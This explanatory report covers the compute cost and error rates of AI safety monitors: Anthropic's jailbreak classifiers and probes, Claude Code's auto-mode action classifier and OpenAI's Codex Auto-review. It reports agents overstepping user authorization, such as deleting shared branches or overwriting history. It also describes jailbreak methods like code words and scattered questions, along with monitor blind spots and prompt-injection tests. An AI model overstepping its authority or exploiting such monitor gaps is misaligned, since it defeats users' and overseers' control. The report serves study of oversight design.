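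The price gap between OpenAI's large and small models also widened in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna's input price was a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's before the summer cuts and a twentieth afterward. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price. The ratio is now an eightieth, because GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper. Google's gap has widened less. For new input, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs an eighth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about a thirteenth as much as Carbon. That gap grew only because Google raised the flagship's price faster than the small model's.

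List prices thus suggest that the price gap between the smallest and largest models widened in the second half of 2026, though a single launch or the end of a promotion can undo much of that. Middle-sized models haven't become as cheap. A Sonnet or Sol monitor costs a quarter as much per new token as the flagship it checks, while in 2024 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Opus. Developers can make the large savings only if the smallest models can handle their monitoring.

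## Anthropic's classifiers on chat traffic: from about a quarter of inference cost to about one percent

Anthropic's chat classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. In early 2025 the screening added about a quarter to the cost of running the model. A year later Anthropic put the figure at about 1%.

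### Two small models guarding a larger one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both. They trained two classifiers on these examples, both starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the answer. Together the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an overhead of 23.7%.

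That figure is calculated from list prices, not from measured chip time. In 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Between them, the two classifiers read the same 19,930 tokens at Haiku's $0.80 per million and wrote almost nothing, which cost 1.6 cents. The overhead is therefore 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The calculation treats the classifiers' instructions as cached and free.

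Nearly all of the 23.7% comes from processing prompts. Answers were only 3% of the tokens, so the classifier that processes them adds less than one percentage point.

By the same method, classifiers the size of Sonnet would add 89% to inference cost. If they also wrote 230 to 250 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the length Sharma and colleagues measured, they would add 100%. An early prototype used Sonnet to guard Sonnet, and it refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking that prototype, not the Haiku version. The Haiku version blocked 95% of automated attacks, while Sonnet without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the Haiku version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

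### Reusing the main model's computation

Because most of the cost comes from prompts, Cunningham and colleagues looked only at prompts in their 2025 comparison of cheaper classifiers. They trained every design on the same set of about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts, and the researchers disguised many with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. The test set had about 4,000 more generated attacks and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked the earlier classifiers. The researchers measured the share of attacks each design caught at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

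Four of the designs were separate models that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's compute. The others reused what the main model had already computed. The simplest was a probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt and scored the average. A second probe scored every token, kept a running average that favored recent tokens, and reported the highest value the average reached. A third added a question to the end of the text about whether it was harmful, and read the activations there. The last design retrained only a copy of the main model's final layer to answer the same question.

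| Design | Cost, % of main model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.1 | Worse than the 0.6% model |
| Probe, running average | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About equal to the 25% model |

The plain average does badly on long prompts because harmless text dilutes a short dangerous passage. The running average fixes this with almost no extra compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The researchers think the retrained layer does well because it builds on a larger model, which handles unfamiliar attacks better.

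The 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative figures, not real costs. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios, since one layer takes less compute than a separate model a quarter the size. The small models might also have done better with more training.

A larger gap is that nobody attacked these designs directly. The prompts in the test set came from people who were attacking other classifiers, on other Claude models, and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse against someone who targets them, partly because the probes are built into the model under attack.

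### The cost of two stages

A developer can also run a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flags. Every exchange pays for the first stage and a share of them pays for the second, so the average cost is:

cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the share passed to the second stage is roughly the first stage's false alarm rate. The table uses the illustrative compute figures from the 2025 comparison, with a second stage that uses either as much compute as the main model or a quarter as much.

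| First stage | Second stage | 1% passed on | 5% passed on | 10% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (0.1%) | 100% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Probe (0.1%) | 25% | 0.35% | 1.35% | 2.6% |
| Retrained layer (4.25%) | 100% | 5.25% | 9.25% | 14.25% |
| Retrained layer (4.25%) | 25% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.75% |

With a probe as the first stage, almost all of the cost comes from the second stage, so halving the share of traffic passed on nearly halves the total. The retrained layer catches more attacks but adds at least 4.25% to inference cost, even if it passes on very little. In the 2025 comparison, where the second stage was a classifier as large as the main model, both first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The running-average probe was the better first stage when the total cost was below 5%.

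The system refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage can flag liberally. But an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage, and the stronger model never checks an attack that fools the first-stage probe. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 3% of those it receives, the pair misses about 5%.

### The 2026 system

Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through a block of code and have the model reassemble it, or to have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A classifier that reads only the answer can't identify what the code words stand for. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore first tried a single "exchange classifier", again built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than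 the previous generation.

They then put a model about a third as expensive in front of a newer second-stage classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. By the formula, this costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share the researchers report, so they replaced it with a cheaper probe.

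| System | Relative compute | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while that model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The verdict on those exchanges is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Keeping the probe's score helps because the two make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe and a small classifier together caught more attacks than two separate classifiers did.

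Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe needs with Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the separate 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion. The probe uses about 0.005% as much computation as the smaller model and less than 0.001% as much as the larger one, so the 0.1% in the earlier comparison was, if anything, too high.

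Google DeepMind has found similar savings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Together, the probe and Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Google now runs such probes on Gemini.

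The counts of serious attacks are too small to rank the newer Anthropic systems. One success in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 could easily come from the same underlying rate. The evidence suggests that the 2026 system is no weaker than the exchange classifier, which uses far more compute. In about 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

### What "40 times cheaper" compares

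The researchers say their final system uses 40 times less compute than their own exchange classifier, which is at 150 in the table. It uses about 29 times less than the previous generation, which is at 100. That previous generation is a later version of the system Anthropic described in 2025, with a smaller model to read the answers, and it guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The formula also shows where the saving came from. If the two-stage system costs 27.8 and that is 0.43 of the second stage's cost on all traffic, the second stage alone would cost about 64. Sending it only 5.5% of traffic brings this down to 3.5, as in the table. The newer classifier is therefore about 2.3 times cheaper than the old exchange classifier, and running it on one exchange in 18 supplies the rest. (The researchers credit the newer classifier with a threefold saving, so some of their round numbers don't fit together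 exactly.)

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The 23.7% from 2025 was for the much cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two percentages have different denominators. At list prices and with the 2025 mix of prompts and answers, a Haiku 4.5 classifier that reads 5.5% of traffic would add 1.6% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5 but 0.3% to the cost of Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated its 1%, which may be higher than 0.3% because Opus 4's price was high relative to what it cost to run.

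Comparing refusal rates requires similar care. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with the first published version's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But the previous generation in the 2026 table had already reached 0.073%, and the exchange classifier refused less than the final system. The researchers measured the 0.05% on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored real conversations without interrupting them.

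The 1% estimate also applies to a narrow set of topics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. These broader classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions, passing the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries, but the classifiers clearly affected users far more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards. The 1% estimate predates both launches.

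### Screening while the model writes

None of these systems has to hold back a whole answer until a check finishes. A probe can score each token as soon as the main model has processed it. If the probe uses a running average, the server has to store only one number between tokens.

Separate classifiers can check an answer while the model generates it. The 2025 output classifier updated its score at every token and stopped the answer when the score passed a threshold. The exchange classifier checks tokens in batches and keeps the earlier text in its cache, so it processes only the new tokens each time. In the 2026 system, a second model runs only on the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates.

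This works because a partial answer is usually of little use to an attacker. In about 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 cases where their classifier stopped an answer only after harmful information had appeared. The lag has to stay short, though. During their testing program, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, after the classifier flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to the bug.

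### Why agents are harder

A shell command takes effect all at once, so the harness has to hold it until the monitor returns a verdict. If a probe screened every action in the 60-step session and sent 5.5% of them to a second stage that took one second each, the agent would wait about three seconds in twelve minutes.

The cost rises much more. A monitor at a quarter of the model's price that rereads the whole record without a cache adds 157% to the bill for the 60-step session. Running it at 5.5% of steps would add 8.6%. That figure is the upper end, because some of the agent's escalations would come soon enough after the last one for part of the record to still be in the cache. On the 2025 chat traffic, priced without caching, a second stage with the same price ratio and escalation rate would add 1.2%.

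Keeping the share at 5.5% may be difficult, because probes that work on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. A plain-average probe missed 99% of the attacks, and a more elaborate probe that learns which tokens to weight missed 88%. The running-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 comparison missed only 2%, but it flagged 14% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1% of the harmless short ones. In a two-stage system, the second stage would have to process those false alarms, which would raise its cost.

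Better designs help with long prompts. Without any training on long text, the probe that the Google researchers chose for further work missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. The tests used single long requests rather than records of an agent at work.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, a chat user who asks one question has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrongly refused. If the same rate applies to each action and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 60 actions per session would be wrongly stopped at least once in about 3% of sessions.

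Monitoring actions also requires a different kind of judgment. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognize the subject. But the same command to delete a directory may be what one user wanted and a disaster for another. The monitor therefore has to check the action against what the user allowed, as the two-stage check in Claude Code's auto mode does. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chatbot with preset questions, and they leave open how well the method would work elsewhere.

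## Claude Code's auto mode: a check before each consequential command

Claude Code used to require the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to approve the action. Anthropic calls this monitor a classifier. The agent waits for the decision, so this is blocking review. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August.

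According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not a small model and cost 60% as much per input token as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, lists only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as models that could work in auto mode. In a Sonnet session, the monitor therefore cost as much per token as the agent. The savings come from checking few actions and reading little text at each check.

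### One command's path

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude Code first compares each action with the user's own rules, which can allow it, deny it or require the user's approval. If no rule applies, a command that only reads data, such as listing branches, runs without a check. A command that changes something on the server, such as deleting a branch, goes to a classifier. The classifier's prompt contains fixed instructions, the user's messages, the agent's earlier commands and the new command. In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If it outputs "yes", the same model gets the same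 prompt with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding.

Anthropic would want this command blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its command, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

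### Skipping low-risk actions

The classifier does not check file reads, file searches or edits to files inside the project. A developer can inspect and undo those edits through version control, which records changes to the project's files.

The exemption saves time because a check can take much longer than the action itself. SyFI TraceLab, a website with measurements of coding agents, gives a median of 27 milliseconds for reading a file and 75 milliseconds for editing one. A one-second check would make the median edit take 14 times as long. *TraceLab* (2026), the accompanying paper, puts the median for Claude's shell commands below one second, so the same check would more than double the wait for a typical command. It would add proportionally less to a whole session, because calls that run for more than a minute account for 92% of the time Claude spends on tool calls, though they make up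 only 4.9% of the calls.

An exempt action can still lead to harm later. An agent could write a destructive script inside the project without a check and then run it. Running the script does need a check, and the classifier's prompt includes the earlier edit, so the classifier can assess what the script would do. Edits to some project files aren't exempt, such as those that store the repository's history or Claude Code's own settings.

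The user's own rules could also let dangerous commands skip the check. Many people allow every Python command, for example, to avoid constant prompts. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one test command. A stricter setting, listed in the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, sends every shell command to the classifier.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of checks in other ways. According to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier's approval of a network address stayed valid until new content entered the conversation. Now the agent lists the addresses a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. In a feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once instead of reviewing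 each call, but it has to predict from the program what the calls will do.

### Shortening the record

The classifier doesn't see the main model's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The main reason is security. An agent's explanation could persuade the classifier that a bad action is fine, and a web page or file could contain instructions written by an attacker. (A separate probe screens tool results for such instructions before the main model reads them.)

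Leaving this text out also improved accuracy. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on a set of cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

In the 60-step example session, removing the tool results cuts the record's growth by at least three quarters. By September, Claude Code was also leaving out the agent's file reads and searches.

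### Reasoning only after a flag

The first stage has instructions to block when in doubt, and only the actions it flags go to the second, reasoning stage. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage reads almost all of its prompt from the cache.

The table applies these choices one at a time to the 60-step session, at the launch prices of Opus 4.6 for the agent and Sonnet 4.6 for the classifier. It assumes 20 of the 60 actions need a check, the fixed instructions are 10,000 tokens long, the user's messages total 1,000 tokens, and each round of reasoning uses 300 tokens. As in the earlier example, a one-word check takes one second and reasoning adds three seconds. Successive checks share a cache.

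| Design | Cost | Overhead | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 60 actions, with the whole record and reasoning | $2.08 | 61% | 240 s |
| Check only 20 actions | $0.95 | 28% | 80 s |
| Also shorten the record | $0.36 | 11% | 80 s |
| Also reason only after a flag | $0.29 | 9% | 27 s |

The exempt list and the shorter record save most of the money. Limiting the reasoning lowers the overhead by only about two percentage points, but it cuts the waiting time by two thirds. Without the cache, that small saving would disappear, because the second stage would read its prompt at full price and the overhead would be 12%, slightly more than with reasoning at every check.

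The overhead estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the cache is reused from one check to the next. Anthropic describes reuse only between the two stages of a single check, and without reuse across checks the overhead would be 48%. The second is the length of the fixed instructions, which is also a guess. At launch they contained more than 20 rules on what to block, and the documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action.

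An outside test suggests that the instructions may be much longer than 10,000 tokens. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. They counted 6.2 approval calls per task and estimated that the classifier cost up to 5.5 cents per task, compared with 0.35 cents for the agent. That is an overhead of almost 1,600%, though the estimate ignores caching and the agent was unusually cheap. At that estimate, the classifier cost about 0.9 cents per call, which would buy up to 44,000 input tokens at Luna's list price since the summer. The tasks were short, so most of those tokens were probably instructions. With 40,000 tokens of instructions, the final design in the table would have an overhead of 17%.

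### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it treated as harmless. The second was 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic took these from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the system.

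| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On harmless traffic, the reasoning stage therefore runs on 8.5% of checks, or about one in 12. In a session with 20 harmless checks, it runs 1.7 times on average and the system wrongly blocks 0.08 actions, or one action in every 12 or 13 sessions. With the first stage alone, the average session would have 1.7 wrong blocks. (These rates could be higher per check if the 10,000 calls included some that normally skip the classifier, which Anthropic doesn't say.)

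The second stage saves more than it costs. Each wrong block costs about 2.5% of the main model's bill, so avoiding 1.6 of them saves about 4%, while the second stage costs 0.6%.

But the second stage also lets more harmful actions through. Of the 52 overeager actions, the first stage alone missed three or four, while the full system missed about nine, because the second stage approved five or six that the first had rightly flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

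The 17% is a rough estimate. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that someone noticed, and the classifier may do worse on harmful actions that no one noticed.

Anthropic later improved the classifier using successful artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, had inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work. This uses some tokens, but far fewer than putting every tool result back into the prompt.

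### Compared with people

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

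The gap is too large to be chance, but the testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they weren't working on their own projects and a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Each session contained only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one. It also measured only how often each side missed a dangerous command, not how often either would block a harmless one.

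Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Here users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode's overhead depends on what the user would do otherwise. A user who would approve every command by hand waits much less, because a model does the check instead of a person. For a user who would run the agent without any checks, all of the classifier's compute and delay is extra.

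### Harm that isn't in the command

The classifier never sees the results of file reads, so it can't read a script that was already in the project. Wu and colleagues tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

Auto mode blocked the damaging command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 3.9% of the twins, so it couldn't tell them apart. The file was gone or overwritten at the end of 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without any approval system. Wu and colleagues used Luna as the classifier and designed the tasks to hide the harm, so these results don't apply directly to ordinary use of auto mode. But a better classifier wouldn't fully solve the problem if the evidence isn't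 in its prompt.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the approving model a short report of what changed. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, with the same agent and approving model, the damage rate fell to 6.9%. On a second set of tasks, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, a couple of hundred tokens. Adding the report raised the total cost per task on that set from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the trial run took about half a second per allowed command. A monitor that reads little text can therefore be much more accurate if the text describes the command's effects.

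### How long a check takes

At launch, Anthropic said that auto mode might have "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". In August it said that auto mode adds a small number of tokens to each tool call. It hasn't published a figure for the extra tokens or the delay. Wu and colleagues timed six other ways of approving commands but gave no figure for auto mode's delay.

Their other results give a rough range. A small classifier on a local chip, Qwen3Guard, took a median of 0.31 seconds. Luna took 3.3 seconds when it read the whole conversation and wrote a short reason for its decision, and the slowest 5% of those checks took more than 11 seconds. Auto mode's first stage writes only one token, which should make it faster than the Luna check, but it uses a larger model and a long prompt. If each check takes between 0.31 and 3.3 seconds, 20 checks would add 6 to 66 seconds to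 the 12-minute example session, or 1% to 9%.

In September 2026 Anthropic moved the classifier to its own servers for most sessions and stopped billing those checks separately. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent reference page, dates the change to version 2.1.278, released on September 19. Previously, Claude Code received the proposed command, sent it back to Anthropic with part of the record, and waited for a verdict. Now a single request covers both the command and its review, which should save a trip over the network.

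When Claude Code has to send classifier requests itself, they go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic doesn't name the model it uses when the review runs on its servers.

If the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code refuses to run the action. After ten such responses in a row, Anthropic may have Claude Code end the agent's turn.

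## Codex Auto-review: a stronger reviewer for the few actions that leave the sandbox

A developer can run a more capable monitor on a few actions instead of a small one on every action. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with Auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change or connect to. Most actions stay inside the sandbox and run without review. If an action needs to leave it, a second model has to approve the action first.

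OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits for a code repository. Commands can change files in the project folder, except the repository's history and Codex's own settings. They can read most files on the machine, but they can't use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so no model has to judge the commands and the sandbox uses no tokens.

Before Auto-review, users had to either approve each request to go beyond these limits, even a harmless one to download a library, or choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new mode as a middle way between the two. The sandbox stays the same, but requests go to a model instead of the user.

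### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower task. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that trigger a review: shell commands that request more permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools that need approval. The reviewer reads the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning.

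Unlike auto mode's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees tool results, so it can take into account what earlier commands returned. But those results also add text to process and can contain instructions planted by an attacker. The reviewer can also run read-only commands to look up missing context. Each lookup needs at least one more model call, but OpenAI says lookups are rare, which limits the added compute and time.

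The reviewer's decision depends on how risky the action is and whether the user authorized it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a policy that allows low-risk and medium-risk actions unless a rule forbids them. High-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user authorized them, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions.

At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, set to low effort. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. They give no scores for other models, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a stronger reviewer adds.

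Outsiders can't tell which model reviews the actions now. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a blog post, reports that a change to the public code on April 16 replaced the name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review", and it treats the new name as a sign of a specialized model. But OpenAI still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking two weeks later, so the new name may have referred to the same model at first. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which runs to November 18, mentions changes to the reviewer but doesn't name its model.

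### What happens to 10,000 actions

In an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

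At these rates, the 60-step example session would need about four reviews. The reviewer would deny an action in roughly one session in 24, and the user would have to step in about once every 56 sessions.

The added cost is:

overhead = share of actions reviewed × cost of one review ÷ cost of one step of the main model

If a review uses as much compute as a step, reviewing 7.2% of actions adds about 7% to total compute, and reviewing every action would double it.

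The 7.2% depends on how the company sets up the sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that reduce the number of requests. Codex may write to employees' usual development folders, connect to approved domains, and run certain harmless commands outside the sandbox without asking. A team with a tighter sandbox would need more reviews.

Loosening the limits saves money only by removing actions from review, and some users loosen them far too much. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals. OpenAI recommends narrower exceptions.

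### What one review costs

OpenAI says only that the extra model calls can add to a customer's usage. It doesn't give the cost of a review or the length of the shortened transcript, but the example session allows a rough estimate. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the main model, the 60 steps cost $3.83, or 6.4 cents each. At Astra's prices, a review would also cost about 6.4 cents if the reviewer read about 6,500 tokens without a cache and wrote 300. If it read 20,000 tokens, a review would cost 17 cents, raising the overhead from 7% to 19%.

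The next table assumes that in each review, the reviewer reads the whole record from its own cache and writes 300 tokens. The right-hand column assumes four reviews, one at every fourteenth step.

| Reviewer of a GPT-6.2 Astra agent | All 60 actions | Four actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Cutting the number of reviews from 60 to four, a 93% reduction, lowers the cost by only about 70%, because the reviewer still has to read most of the session once at full price. Shortening the transcript avoids part of that expense. Reusing the cache also helps, and the November 18 release notes list a change titled "Reuse Guardian reviewer history for direct reviews" (Guardian is the reviewer's name in the code). The notes don't give the savings.

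### A dearer reviewer or more checks

A developer who reviews 7.2% of actions can spend 14 times as much on each review as one who reviews every action, for the same total cost. That would once have paid for a much better model, but Sol now costs 20 times as much per new token as Luna, and Astra costs 80 times as much. In the table, reviewing every action with Luna costs less than reviewing four actions with Sol.

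A developer who considered only price would now run the smallest model on every action. The stronger reviewer is worth using only if it is more accurate or makes the agent wait less.

Reviewing all 60 actions with Luna would add more than three minutes to the 12-minute session, or 28%, if each check took 3.3 seconds, the time Wu and colleagues measured for a typical check. Reviewing only 7.2% of the actions with the stronger reviewer would add about 22 seconds, or 3%, if each review took five seconds. A Luna monitor that answered in one word would be faster, but it would run 14 times as many checks, so each would have to take about a third of a second to match the stronger reviewer's total delay.

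Full access has no such delay, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review gives up speed for security by comparison. They track the delay in production but don't publish it.

### How accurate the reviewer is

OpenAI tested how often Auto-review would interrupt work by running it on requests from March 2026 that users had approved by hand. It approved 99.1% of them. When actions that never left the sandbox are included, 99.93% of actions went ahead.

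If every request that users approved was harmless, the false alarm rate was 0.9% of reviews. People approve commands they haven't understood, so some of the denials may have been right and the true rate may be lower. Even at 0.9%, false alarms would add very little compute or time, since so few actions reach the reviewer.

To estimate misses, OpenAI used artificial cases, because its ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions.

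| Artificial test | Share denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running remote code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The reviewer let through almost one in ten of the overeager actions, which included weakening security settings and running operations that can't be undone. It was also tested on prompt injection, where the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. It caught nearly all the attacks in the three categories that OpenAI puts in its main results. In a footnote, OpenAI gives the lower score for all categories and says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't consider them serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed.

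The MonitoringBench score counts a session as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. In normal use the reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so the 96.1% is weak evidence of how well it would catch attacks that can succeed inside the sandbox.

The Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode's classifier missed 17%, but OpenAI tested on artificial incidents and Anthropic on real ones, so these results don't show which is better. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

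### Denials and timeouts

After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It can try something safer or ask the user. A safer attempt adds at least one step, which costs about 6 cents and takes about 12 seconds in the example session. If the attempt also has to leave the sandbox, it needs another review. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution without help after more than half of denials.

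Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. If each review had an independent 0.9% chance of denial, three reviews in a row would all be denied less than once in a million times. In practice, the rule is likely to stop an agent that keeps attempting the same thing, including one that tries different wordings to get past the reviewer.

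An interruption can delay the work far longer than the reviews themselves. If an agent working overnight stops at midnight, nothing more happens until the user returns. The user can then pick a recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry, with the user's approval in its context, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

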